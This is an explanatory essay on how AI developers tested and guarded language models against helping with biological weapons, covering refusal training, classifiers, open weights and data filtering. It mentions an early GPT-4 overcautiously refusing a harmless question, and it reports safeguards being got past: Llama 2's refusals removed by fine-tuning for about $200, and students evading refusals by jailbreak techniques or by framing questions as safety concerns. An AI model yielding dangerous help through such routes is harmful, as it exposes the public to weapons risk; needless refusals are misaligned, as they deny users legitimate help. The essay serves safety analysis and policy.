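Anthropic's models became much better at biology. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that they were approaching human experts at understanding laboratory protocols and at manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, did better than the experts at planning molecular cloning, a routine laboratory technique, though the models were still worse than people at reading scientific figures. These written tests covered skills useful in ordinary research, so they measure dual-use knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

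In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could give this much help, but it added the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule that out. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 for much the same reason.

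That fits the cautious version of the forecast fairly well. Anthropic had expected the risk to become real within two to three years instead of five or more, and within two years it was treating the risk as serious enough to act on. But Anthropic made the prediction, wrote the standard and judged whether its model might meet it, so it would be better if outside groups did more of this work.

The evidence for the stronger version, in which AI fills in all the missing pieces, is much weaker. Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and found it a useful "force multiplier" that was not capable of novel insights. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, reports similar results for biology. Such an assistant makes capable people faster, which is worrying, but Amodei had told the senators to expect more than that. In September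 2025, Anthropic still described language models as a "potential" source of biological risk in the title of *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

Counting attacks cannot settle the question either. Amodei's written forecast was about models without suitable safeguards, and Anthropic and its main competitors added safeguards. If nobody uses a model to make a weapon, this may be because the safeguards worked, the models were never useful enough, or very few people want to make one. Outsiders also cannot check whether models now fill in all the missing pieces, because Anthropic never published a list of them, and doing so would have been reckless.

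### What other developers disclosed in 2023

Anthropic's account was short, but two other major developers published even less about biology that year. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the models that Meta released with open weights in July. More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings marginal and said it had mitigated them, but it did not describe the tests.

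*Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), Google's December report on its Gemini models, listed potential biohazards, persuasion and cybersecurity among the dangerous capabilities that Google was continuing to test for. It gave no result for biology.

| Model and date | Testing disclosed | Findings disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts tested for help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Faster research in some cases, many vague or wrong answers; no counts or error rates |
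| Llama 2, July 2023 | Tests for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons | "Marginal" findings; no details |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | More than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, described in a separate post that names no model | Expert-level answers infrequent in most areas and frequent in others; no scores |
| Gemini, December 2023 | Continuing tests for potential biohazards | None for biology |

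Readers cannot use the table to rank the models by danger without knowing how many biology specialists took part, what they asked, or any scores. Meta's "marginal" and Anthropic's "likely small today" could describe similar levels of risk, or Meta's testers may have been less persistent or worked with less capable models. "Mitigated" also means less for Llama 2 than for the other three models because its weights were open.

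All four companies were among the seven that made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised internal and external security testing of their systems, with biosecurity as one of the named concerns. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments at the hearing but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Google's only mention of biohazards came almost five months later.

Developers often withheld information on less sensitive subjects too. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a comparison of developers by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that none of them disclosed the effects of their flagship models after release, such as how many people used them. User numbers would not help anyone build a weapon, so security cannot fully explain how little the companies published.

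In March 2024, Anthropic changed its practice by including assessments of catastrophic risk in the *Claude 3 Model Card* itself. The company had committed to these assessments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on a model to the model's abilities.

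## Why did the reports treat information as the danger?

The GPT-4 card listed information as one "ingredient" of a weapon, along with laboratory equipment and controlled materials, which export rules and special licences often make hard to get. OpenAI did not claim that information, or access to GPT-4, is enough by itself to make a weapon.

Information also comes early in the process. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological weapons and set out a typical chain of events. Someone forms a harmful intention, turns it into a biological idea and then into data, makes something living from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. A chatbot that answers questions helps mostly near the start. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole chain instead of measuring only what a model knows about biology.

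OpenAI did not explain why it concentrated on information anyway, but it probably did so because chatbots supply information. GPT-4 could not provide a laboratory or an export licence, so a company assessing what its product added to the risk would naturally start with the information it gave people.

Information is also easier to test than laboratory skills. An expert can read an answer and mark the errors in a few minutes. To find out whether a model improves someone's laboratory skills, researchers need a laboratory, weeks of the participants' time and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. They can't test the whole process, because that would mean making a weapon.

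A search engine also provides a ready baseline. Peppin and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. To measure the marginal risk from information a model provides, a tester only has to look up the same questions online. Other kinds of help, such as the guidance a patient colleague gives in the lab, have no equally convenient baseline.

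These are good reasons to test information first, but they are mostly about convenience. They would apply just as well if information were the least important ingredient.

### How public information can be dangerous

Most of what GPT-4 told its testers was already public. A September 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that "much, if not all" of the dual-use knowledge in chatbots was available to anyone with above-average search skills. If so, what harm does a model do by repeating it?

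The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one answer 12 years before GPT-4. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He distinguished several kinds, including data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint; idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details; and attention hazards, which come from pointing at something people could already have known.

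In the ginger biscuit example, the full recipe is a data hazard for the bakery. A remark that the secret is in the sugar is an idea hazard, since a good baker could work out the rest. A newspaper report of which of the thousand recipes on the forum is the real one is an attention hazard, even though the recipe has been public for years.

Bostrom took attention hazards seriously because there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a huge search for the ones that work. Pointing out the most promising options shortens that search. OpenAI's findings fit this quite well. GPT-4 described common routes to weapons, including some that had succeeded in the past, and saved the testers hours of research. A chatbot's user also no longer needs the above-average search skills that the Bulletin article assumed.

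Bostrom was only cataloguing possible harms, though. He said he was not trying to establish how common or serious they were, or how they compared with the benefits of sharing information. His argument shows that public facts can be dangerous, but not how dangerous GPT-4's answers were. His definition also covers only true information, so a model that is often wrong is a smaller information hazard than it seems from its fluent answers.

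Warnings can be attention hazards too. In one of Bostrom's examples, public concern about viral attacks may lead an adversary to see viruses as a promising weapon. The companies and senators who warned about biological threats in the summer of 2023 took a similar risk, which gave the companies another reason to keep their findings vague.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The focus on information also suited the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic were building. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguished language models from what he called biological design tools. These tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink first released the paper in June 2023, three months after the GPT-4 card.

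Sandbrink expected language models mainly to widen access, so that more people could do what a few experts can already do. Design tools might instead raise the ceiling of harm by helping a sophisticated group make something worse than anything that exists. He was most worried about the two together, which could enable many more people to cause that greater harm.

If language models mostly spread what people have already written down, it makes sense to test them on existing information. GPT-4's results mostly fit this description. Testers found known facts faster with the model but could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. However, GPT-4 also identified mutations that affect a pathogen's ability to cause disease, which is closer to design. Sandbrink himself expected the distinction to blur as language models let people operate design tools in plain English.

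He called the risks largely speculative and left open whether the language models of the time were better than search engines for learning about dual-use topics.

### Four kinds of help called "knowledge"

When the companies wrote about information or knowledge, they could mean any of four different abilities: recalling a fact, gathering scattered facts, explaining them to a novice or criticising a user's plan.

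A model that recalls the oven temperature for the biscuits works like a reference book, and testers can check it against a list of correct answers. Gathering scattered facts takes more work. The temperature may be on the forum, the type of flour in an old interview with the baker and the resting time in a comment under a video. Each fact is easy to find for someone who knows where to look, but most of the value is in having them together. OpenAI's phrase "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" covers both recall and gathering, though gathering probably accounted for most of the hours its testers saved.

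A beginner may be stuck without an explanation that an expert doesn't need. Sandbrink thought language models had an advantage over search engines because they can adapt an answer to a non-expert and mention things the user did not know to ask about. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, despite having a doctorate in virology, overlooked a basic distinction in the relevant biology. ChatGPT readily explained the point in June 2023. Sandbrink acknowledged that the cult also failed for other reasons.

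Criticizing a user's plan is the least like looking something up, because the model has to apply general knowledge to a new case. If a user plans to bake biscuits for an hour at the oven's highest setting, a model can warn that they will burn, even though no page on the internet discusses that user's plan. OpenAI's testers saw GPT-4 criticize plans for acquiring what a weapon would require.

A model's recall score is therefore weak evidence of its usefulness as a critic, and vice versa. OpenAI's conclusion about the "key risk driver" covered gathering and explaining facts. OpenAI reported separately that attackers might benefit from the model's criticism.

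### The tacit-knowledge objection

Being able to do the laboratory work is different from having any of these four kinds of help. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University in Virginia, has long argued that the lack of this practical ability is the main barrier to making biological weapons. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she criticised the belief that anyone with three ingredients (materials, technology and scientific information) can make such a weapon. She traced this belief to US intelligence statements of the mid-1980s. OpenAI's list of ingredients was almost the same and also left out skill.

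Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people adopted this view because they were used to thinking about nuclear weapons. The materials for a nuclear weapon are scarce and the technology is expensive, so it makes sense to watch who acquires them. Biological equipment and materials have many civilian uses and are easier to buy, so people concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

She agrees with the AI companies that knowledge matters a great deal. George Mason University (2024), in its summary of the interview, described acquiring the necessary knowledge as the obstacle to biological weapons. But she mainly means tacit knowledge, like a baker's feel for when the dough is ready. Language models learn from text, and much of this knowledge was never written down.

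Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best-known evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a weapon that a Russian institute designed and sent to a site in Kazakhstan for production. The staff there received samples and written protocols, which she put at 400 pages in the interview, but they could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole effort took five.

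Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University who has worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, found something similar in a civilian laboratory. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vogel's study of a virus experiment in New York. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning one step that universities teach openly. He eventually succeeded, but failed when he tried it again back home. The scientists suspected that the water was different.

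These cases are good evidence that written instructions are often not enough, even for trained people with the right equipment. They are weaker evidence about how long a small group would need, since the Soviet site was trying to produce a weapon for a state. But a small group would have other problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that secrecy makes it harder for people to share what they know, and that the same intangible obstacles held back both Aum Shinrikyo and large state programmes.

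Her research also gives a reason to be slightly cautious about expert red-teaming. When she asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could do what they had done, they at first said it would be easy. When she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they kept thinking of more things the group would have to know. A specialist who judges a model's answer complete may be supplying the missing skill without noticing.

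### Whether a model can coach

Sandbrink and others reply that a model can do more than provide instructions. Anthropic has pointed out that a sufficiently advanced model, unlike a website, might help someone in real time when a procedure goes wrong. It might also pass on practical know-how that is otherwise hard to get. Harvard's Belfer Center makes the stronger claim that language models and open-source biological tools can already help users troubleshoot their work and "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

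Sandbrink distinguished "somatic" tacit knowledge, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, from "weak" tacit knowledge, tips that people could put into words but seldom write down. He thought AI assistants might help with the tips but do little to teach the somatic kind. He wrote that they might also make "communal" knowledge easier to acquire, which he described as arising where several fields meet, since a model can draw on many disciplines at once.

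Part of this disagreement is about the word "communal", which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses differently. For her, communal knowledge is what a team creates by working together, and no single member has all of it. A model that has read about every relevant discipline may well replace a missing specialist, but it is much less clear that it can replace a team's shared experience.

Another story from the interview shows how a skill can combine written and unwritten parts. During the Cold War, Western scientists could not match Soviet measurements of sapphire quality and suspected that the Soviets had made them up. A Soviet scientist later showed British colleagues how to do the measurement. The Soviets hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. That trick fits into one sentence, and someone could easily learn it from a model. But the British scientists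 still needed about a year of practice to get equally good results.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than Sandbrink and argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive without formal expertise. They also identify elements of success in such projects that a language model can describe in words. Their case shows that amateurs can succeed, but it comes from chemistry. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals, and that expertise with one organism often doesn't carry over to another.

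Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also responds to the idea of AI coaching, arguing that a novice cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even perfect advice is only text, which does not give anyone laboratory skills. Her point about errors was strong in 2023, when GPT-4's longer instructions were often vague or wrong, but it weakens as models improve. Her point about skill does not depend on the model's accuracy, but testing it requires watching people work at a laboratory bench, which Anthropic first tried in 2024 with only eight participants.

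Vogel has been sceptical too. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, a piece mainly about using AI to detect weapons programmes, she wrote that AI systems work with what people can turn into data and are no use for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work. She accepted that AI could become a concern for weapons development but thought the possibility "remains distant".

### How much better information would matter

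The importance of information depends on how the ingredients combine. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that someone who attempts a project has a 0.2 chance of getting the information, a 0.05 chance of having the skill and a 0.3 chance of getting the materials. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003

or 3 in 1,000. Now suppose that a language model doubles the chance of getting the information:

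0.4 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.006

The overall chance also doubles, however small the other two numbers are. This is why information can seem worth guarding even if it is only one of several ingredients.

But the three may not be independent. Perhaps everyone who has the skill can also find the information and get the materials. In that case the weakest step alone decides the result:

min(0.2, 0.05, 0.3) = 0.05

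and with the model's help

min(0.4, 0.05, 0.3) = 0.05

Out of 1,000 people, 50 have the skill, and those 50 succeed with or without the model. The model brings the information to another 200 people, but none of them can use it. (The result is higher than 0.003 because the skilled people in this version lack nothing else. The relevant point is that better information doesn't change it.)

Much of the dispute is about whether the ingredients multiply or the weakest step sets the limit. Someone who thinks they multiply will worry about any model that makes information easier to get. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases seem to fit the weakest-step calculation better, because the staff in Kazakhstan had documents and samples but could not proceed without people who had done the work before.

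Coaching matters in both versions. If the model also doubles the chance of having the skill, from 0.05 to 0.1, multiplication gives

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.012

which is four times the original figure. The weakest-step result also rises, from 0.05 to 0.1. If skill really is the weakest step, a model that explains facts beautifully but cannot teach anyone to work in a laboratory adds nothing, and one that can teach this adds a great deal.

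The number of attempts matters too. Sandbrink suggested that if AI assistants make laboratory work look more achievable, more groups may try it, and one of them may succeed. Doubling the number of attempts, with the same chance of success for each, would double the expected number of successes, however the ingredients combine.

Neither version fits everyone, because people start with different abilities. In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked analysts to distinguish complete beginners from civilian biologists and from former weapons scientists. If a biologist has a 0.5 chance of having the skill and the other numbers stay the same, information becomes the weakest step, at 0.2. When the model doubles that to 0.4, the result rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and materials become the weakest step.

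OpenAI expected GPT-4's information to be most useful to people without formal scientific training. That is plausible if the chance of success is the product of information, skill and materials, since beginners have the most to learn. But if success depends on whichever of these is weakest, the people who gain most are those who have the skill and materials already and lack only a few facts. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

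## Why did refusals look insufficient?

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers and monitored how people used the public versions. Neither company reported removing biological knowledge from its models in 2023. Both found that their safeguards helped, but OpenAI gave reasons to doubt that refusals would be enough for more capable models.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse

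OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 in the usual way, using written demonstrations, human rankings and a reward model trained on the rankings. It told its raters to reward certain refusals and added some artificial demonstrations of refusals in the style it wanted. These were useful because the later stages of training can only reward a behaviour that the model already produces sometimes.

After all this, the model was still "quite brittle", in OpenAI's words. It sometimes misbehaved on requests that the raters' instructions did not clearly cover, and it also refused requests it should have answered. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 declined on the grounds that it did not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. The later version advised against smoking but suggested duty-free shops, among other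 places.

To correct both kinds of mistake, OpenAI added a rule-based classifier, in which GPT-4 itself sorted answers into categories according to written rules. The categories included refusals in the right style, evasive refusals, answers with forbidden content and safe answers. One published set of rules had categories lettered A to R, with separate letters for refusals that gave reasons and refusals that only apologised.

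OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests that OpenAI knew were harmful and for answering those it knew were safe, so needless refusals counted against the model.

OpenAI also wanted the model to answer harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. It had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the classifier to make sure GPT-4 did not refuse them. In the ginger biscuit example, a request for help stealing the recipe might become a request for help keeping a recipe secret.

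After the expert testing, OpenAI collected more data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. It gave no similar example from biology, so outsiders can't tell how much of the refusal training covered it.

### What the 82 per cent figure measures

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. The figure covers disallowed content in general, and GPT-4 could have done much better or much worse on the small part that concerned biological weapons.

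A fall of 82 per cent also leaves some forbidden answers. Suppose that GPT-3.5 had complied with 40 out of 100 such requests (an invented number). GPT-4 would then comply with about seven:

40 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 7

That would be a great improvement for hateful jokes, because each joke does limited harm and there would be far fewer of them. It is less reassuring for weapons, where one correct answer to the right question may matter more than 93 refusals.

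OpenAI measured this on prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, which makes the result more impressive than it would be on everyday questions. But a determined attacker can try prompts that OpenAI didn't think of. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English.

### The filter for erotic text

OpenAI filtered inappropriate erotic text out of GPT-4's pretraining data but reported no such filter for weapons content and did not explain the difference.

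Timing may be part of the explanation. OpenAI began recruiting its outside experts only in the month GPT-4 finished training, so it would have had to repeat pretraining to filter the training data based on their findings.

Erotic text is probably also easier to filter. A word list catches much of it, and a model trained without it can still do most of what customers want well. A paper on how a pathogen causes disease contains few words that would distinguish it from other medical papers.

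OpenAI probably did not filter weapons text out of the dataset, because its document about safety describes a filter for erotic text but mentions none for weapons. It may have done so without saying, since it withheld the details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

### Anthropic's two safeguards

Anthropic relied on classifier-based filters and on training changes that helped the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It called the training changes "straightforward" and gave constitutional AI as an example.

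The filters made it harder to collect the whole chain of accurate information that an attacker often needs. A filter can therefore be useful even if it fails to block some answers.

Anthropic wrote that the training changes "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs, but it published no percentage for either measure. It also had a list of further measures to try "at every step" of developing and deploying a model. Anthropic did not name data filtering, though it would fit on such a list.

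### Abilities that "remain latent"

OpenAI stated the main weakness of refusal training in the conclusion of its system card. It wrote that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, but the fundamental capabilities from pretraining, including the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent".

Another OpenAI result supports this. The company gave GPT-4 school and professional exams, including one in biology, and compared the base model with the version trained on human feedback. The two did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. This evidence is indirect because the exam questions weren't dangerous. Still, the training aimed only to change which questions the model answered, so it would be odd if it had erased dangerous biology knowledge while leaving ordinary biology intact.

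If dangerous knowledge is still in the model, refusals have to work nearly every time. OpenAI wrote that as models and their risks grew, it would become critical for these and other safeguards to reach "extremely high degrees of reliability".

Some invented numbers show how high that might be. Suppose that a model wrongly answers 2 per cent of dangerous requests, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one answer:

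1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

Real attempts are not independent. A model that has refused a question once will probably refuse it again if the wording is similar, so 87 per cent is too high for an attacker who barely rewords the question. But people tell each other what works, so a single success can help many others.

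Research in 2023 found that people could circumvent models' refusals or remove them with further training. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 technical report that its changes had made it harder to elicit bad behaviour, but acknowledged that "doing so is still possible". It said developers should therefore also monitor for abuse and be able to improve their models quickly.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both remedies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer cannot recall downloaded copies and, by default, does not see how people use them. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. If the developer finds a serious gap in the model's refusals after release, it can publish a better version, but users can keep using the old one.

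Limits on who may download a model don't help much either. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as an example of how hard these limits are to enforce. They add that companies hosting open models could work with developers on some monitoring, but this would not cover anyone who runs a model on their own machine.

Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Kapoor and colleagues note that this can weaken safeguards, as it can in open models. OpenAI explicitly left custom fine-tuning out of the GPT-4 system card. But a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training data, test the resulting model or withdraw the service, none of which it can do for a downloaded copy.

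In July 2023, Anthropic warned that, "absent new approaches to mitigation", bad actors could adapt a sufficiently capable open model. The company didn't say what those approaches might be. Removing dangerous knowledge before release is an obvious candidate, and other researchers soon proposed it.

Another answer is to withhold the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models would be too dangerous to release openly, "at least initially", such as those that materially assist the development of biological weapons. The paper did not rule out releasing them later, since society may develop better defences.

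### An experiment with an open model

In October 2023, biosecurity researchers tested what happens when someone removes the refusals from an open model (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). They recruited 17 people from the Boston area. Some had no background in biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology who did not specialise in viruses.

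The participants had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain a dangerous virus from a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that they thought was unlikely to cause a pandemic today. Each participant questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model: Meta's version with its safety training, and a version trained further to remove its refusals. Participants could also search the web.

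Gopal and colleagues told the participants to be open about their pretended bad intentions, though a real bioterrorist would probably hide his. They wanted to learn about future models with excellent safeguards, and no such model existed. Even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards should catch a request from someone who says he wants to kill people, so on such requests the ordinary version could stand in for a model that refuses everything it should.

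Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction closely. Meta's version almost always refused their openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful.

No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. The models also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

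The researchers had worked out the possible routes beforehand, and they then questioned the altered model themselves. They found that it could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which a beginner usually can't. They also reported that Meta's own version had the same abilities, but that users could reach them only by laboriously getting past its refusals. If that is right, it is a good example of what OpenAI meant by latent capabilities.

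Gopal and colleagues estimated that an individual would have to pay roughly $3 million to $6 million for the computing power to train such a model from scratch, whereas removing the refusals had cost $200. An attacker who could not afford to build a capable model could still afford to alter one, so the group concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread dangerous capabilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

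### The missing comparison

Every participant had access to both models and the web. Without a group that used only the internet, Gopal and colleagues could not measure how much the altered model added to what a search engine would provide. OpenAI included such a group in its evaluation of GPT-4 a few months later.

The essay *Propaganda or Science* criticised much of the research on open models and biological weapons for this kind of omission. It proposed two tests for any claim that an open model is dangerous. The model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon.

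A co-author of the experiment, who writes online as "a g", replied to the essay and accepted part of the criticism. The team had considered and rejected a search-engine control before the experiment. The co-author agreed that without one, the experiment did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. But they stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model can act as a cheap expert tutor, which a textbook cannot. They suggested that doubters consider whether they would bet on language models having almost no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years.

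Professional biologists already have laboratories and training, so a model that explains things well may be all they need to work faster. A would-be attacker may lack both, so showing that a model speeds up biologists would not settle whether it would help an attacker.

The experiment does provide decent evidence for a narrower claim, that an open model offers an openly malicious user more than an equally capable closed model with good refusals would. Gopal and colleagues compared the same model with and without its refusals, and found a large difference in what it would tell such a user. But Kapoor and colleagues measure the marginal risk of open models against older technology such as web search as well as against closed models, and the experiment doesn't show whether an open model offers more than web search does. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on biological weapons and several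 other kinds of misuse, and judged it insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

The two versions were not fully separate conditions either, because participants could use one model's answer to write their next question to the other. Participants' opinions of the models are also a rather rough measure of usefulness. These problems matter less for the finding about refusals, because the pattern in the answers was so clear.

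### The case for refusals

Refusals let a developer keep a model more useful for legitimate biology than removing its knowledge would. Vaccine researchers and medical students need to know how pathogens cause disease, and a model that has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones can still teach them. OpenAI's rewritten borderline requests and Anthropic's training changes both served this purpose.

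The developer can also make exceptions to refusals, as OpenAI did with the research-only GPT-4 in its later study. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study in which researchers needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't provide it to any user, even one with good reasons for asking.

Refusals are also fairly easy to update. If testers find a gap, the developer can start collecting examples and training the model on them within a week, without repeating pretraining. The same method can loosen a rule that blocks too many students. OpenAI's experts saw refusals updated this way over several months of testing.

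On a hosted model, refusals also work alongside monitoring. OpenAI used automated classifiers and human reviewers to look for misuse, and it could warn, suspend or ban a user who repeatedly asked for forbidden content. This changes the reliability calculation. If the developer bans an attacker after five attempts, the chance of at least one answer falls from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

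The attacker might open new accounts, but would need 20 of them to get back to 100 attempts. A developer that checks its customers' identities can make opening that many much harder.

The calculation also changes if the attacker needs more than one answer. Suppose that a project requires ten separate pieces of information and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts at each. The chance of getting all ten is

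0.867¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

and the attacker has to send 1,000 dangerous requests to have even that chance. A monitoring system that misses all of them would have to be very poor.

Even critics of open release accepted much of this. Gopal and colleagues wrote that well-aligned models should remain safe as long as developers control access to them and can monitor use, fix weaknesses and prevent modification. The co-author who replied to *Propaganda or Science* thought that customer checks and safeguards on hosted models could address a significant part of the risk while keeping the benefits.

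This defence is strongest against someone who asks many suspicious questions. A trained biologist who lacks only two or three facts, and has an ordinary professional reason to ask for them, may never trigger a refusal. A reviewer who reads the conversation may also see nothing wrong.

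## Who proposed removing the knowledge, and on what argument?

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that developers should leave the most dangerous biology papers out of their models' training data. This early and unusually specific proposal came in June 2023, three months after the GPT-4 card and a month before Anthropic described its biosecurity project. The group, most of whom had ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based its argument on a one-hour class exercise.

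Nine months later, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing such knowledge from models that had already learned it. This turned the idea into a research programme, because anyone with a new method could now try it on the same questions. Researchers still do this. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the WMDP questions and compares its method with the one from 2024.

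### The class exercise

The participants were students and instructors on an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future", excluding anyone with graduate-level scientific training. They worked in three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, and could ask them up to 25 questions. They had an hour to find out how someone might obtain a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

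The chatbots named pathogens that specialists also consider threatening, pointed to published laboratory instructions and suggested ways to make up for missing skills. Soice and colleagues thought an expert would have chosen the same instructions. But the chatbots' answers left out an important obstacle, and Soice and colleagues accepted that the chatbots could not yet reliably guide a beginner through the whole process. They attributed this less to the chatbots' abilities or safeguards than to how little the public knows about which pathogens could cause a pandemic.

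Most of the answers came without a refusal. Two groups got past the occasional refusal with techniques that were easy to find online. The third group presented its questions as safety concerns and met no refusals.

The exercise had no control group, so it could not measure uplift. Students could use search engines on their own phones and laptops, and nobody recorded which source each fact came from. The researchers based their account on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, which probably helped them ask better questions than most beginners would. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this and called the exercise qualitative.

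The exercise is better evidence about refusals, because testing them doesn't require a control group. If three groups of non-scientists can spend an hour with the models and get answers that the developers would have wanted withheld, the refusals are not very reliable. Soice and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback had "demonstrably failed" to keep harmful knowledge from the students.

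### Under 1 per cent of the papers

They based their remedy on the observation that a language model "cannot disclose or conceptually reason using information it lacks". They wanted biosecurity specialists to identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death. Developers would then remove those publications, and related online material, from the training data for new models.

Soice and colleagues estimated that this would mean removing less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, and would eliminate "nearly all of the risk". They called the estimate preliminary and did not explain how they reached it.

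One per cent sounds small, but PubMed lists tens of millions of papers, so it could mean hundreds of thousands. The losses would also be very uneven, since Soice and colleagues expected the vast majority of the relevant papers to come from virology. Suppose that virology makes up 2 per cent of PubMed (an invented figure) and that all the removed papers are about virology. Removing 1 per cent of PubMed would then remove half of virology:

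0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5

The estimate also covers only papers. Soice and colleagues did not say how much related material was elsewhere on the internet, or how a developer would find it all.

They admitted that models trained this way would be less useful for research in the affected fields. They accepted this loss because they thought such contributions were still "distant and theoretical", while the protection would be immediate. That judgement was fair in mid-2023 but harder to defend by early 2025, when Anthropic reported that its models were approaching human experts at several ordinary laboratory-planning tasks.

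Soice and colleagues also thought companies would have good reasons to agree. If someone caused a pandemic with a chatbot's help, the developer might face damages greater than the company's value. Developers of open models would risk a public backlash and very harsh regulation. Besides data filtering, the group called for outside specialists to test any new model larger than GPT-3 before release, and for companies that make DNA to order to screen every request.

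### How to publish a test about secrets

Researchers need test questions to check whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, but good questions about biological weapons are themselves sensitive, as Anthropic had already found. Developers therefore kept such tests private, and Li and colleagues argued that this stopped other researchers from working on remedies. They also thought the existing tests covered too few of the ways someone might misuse a model.

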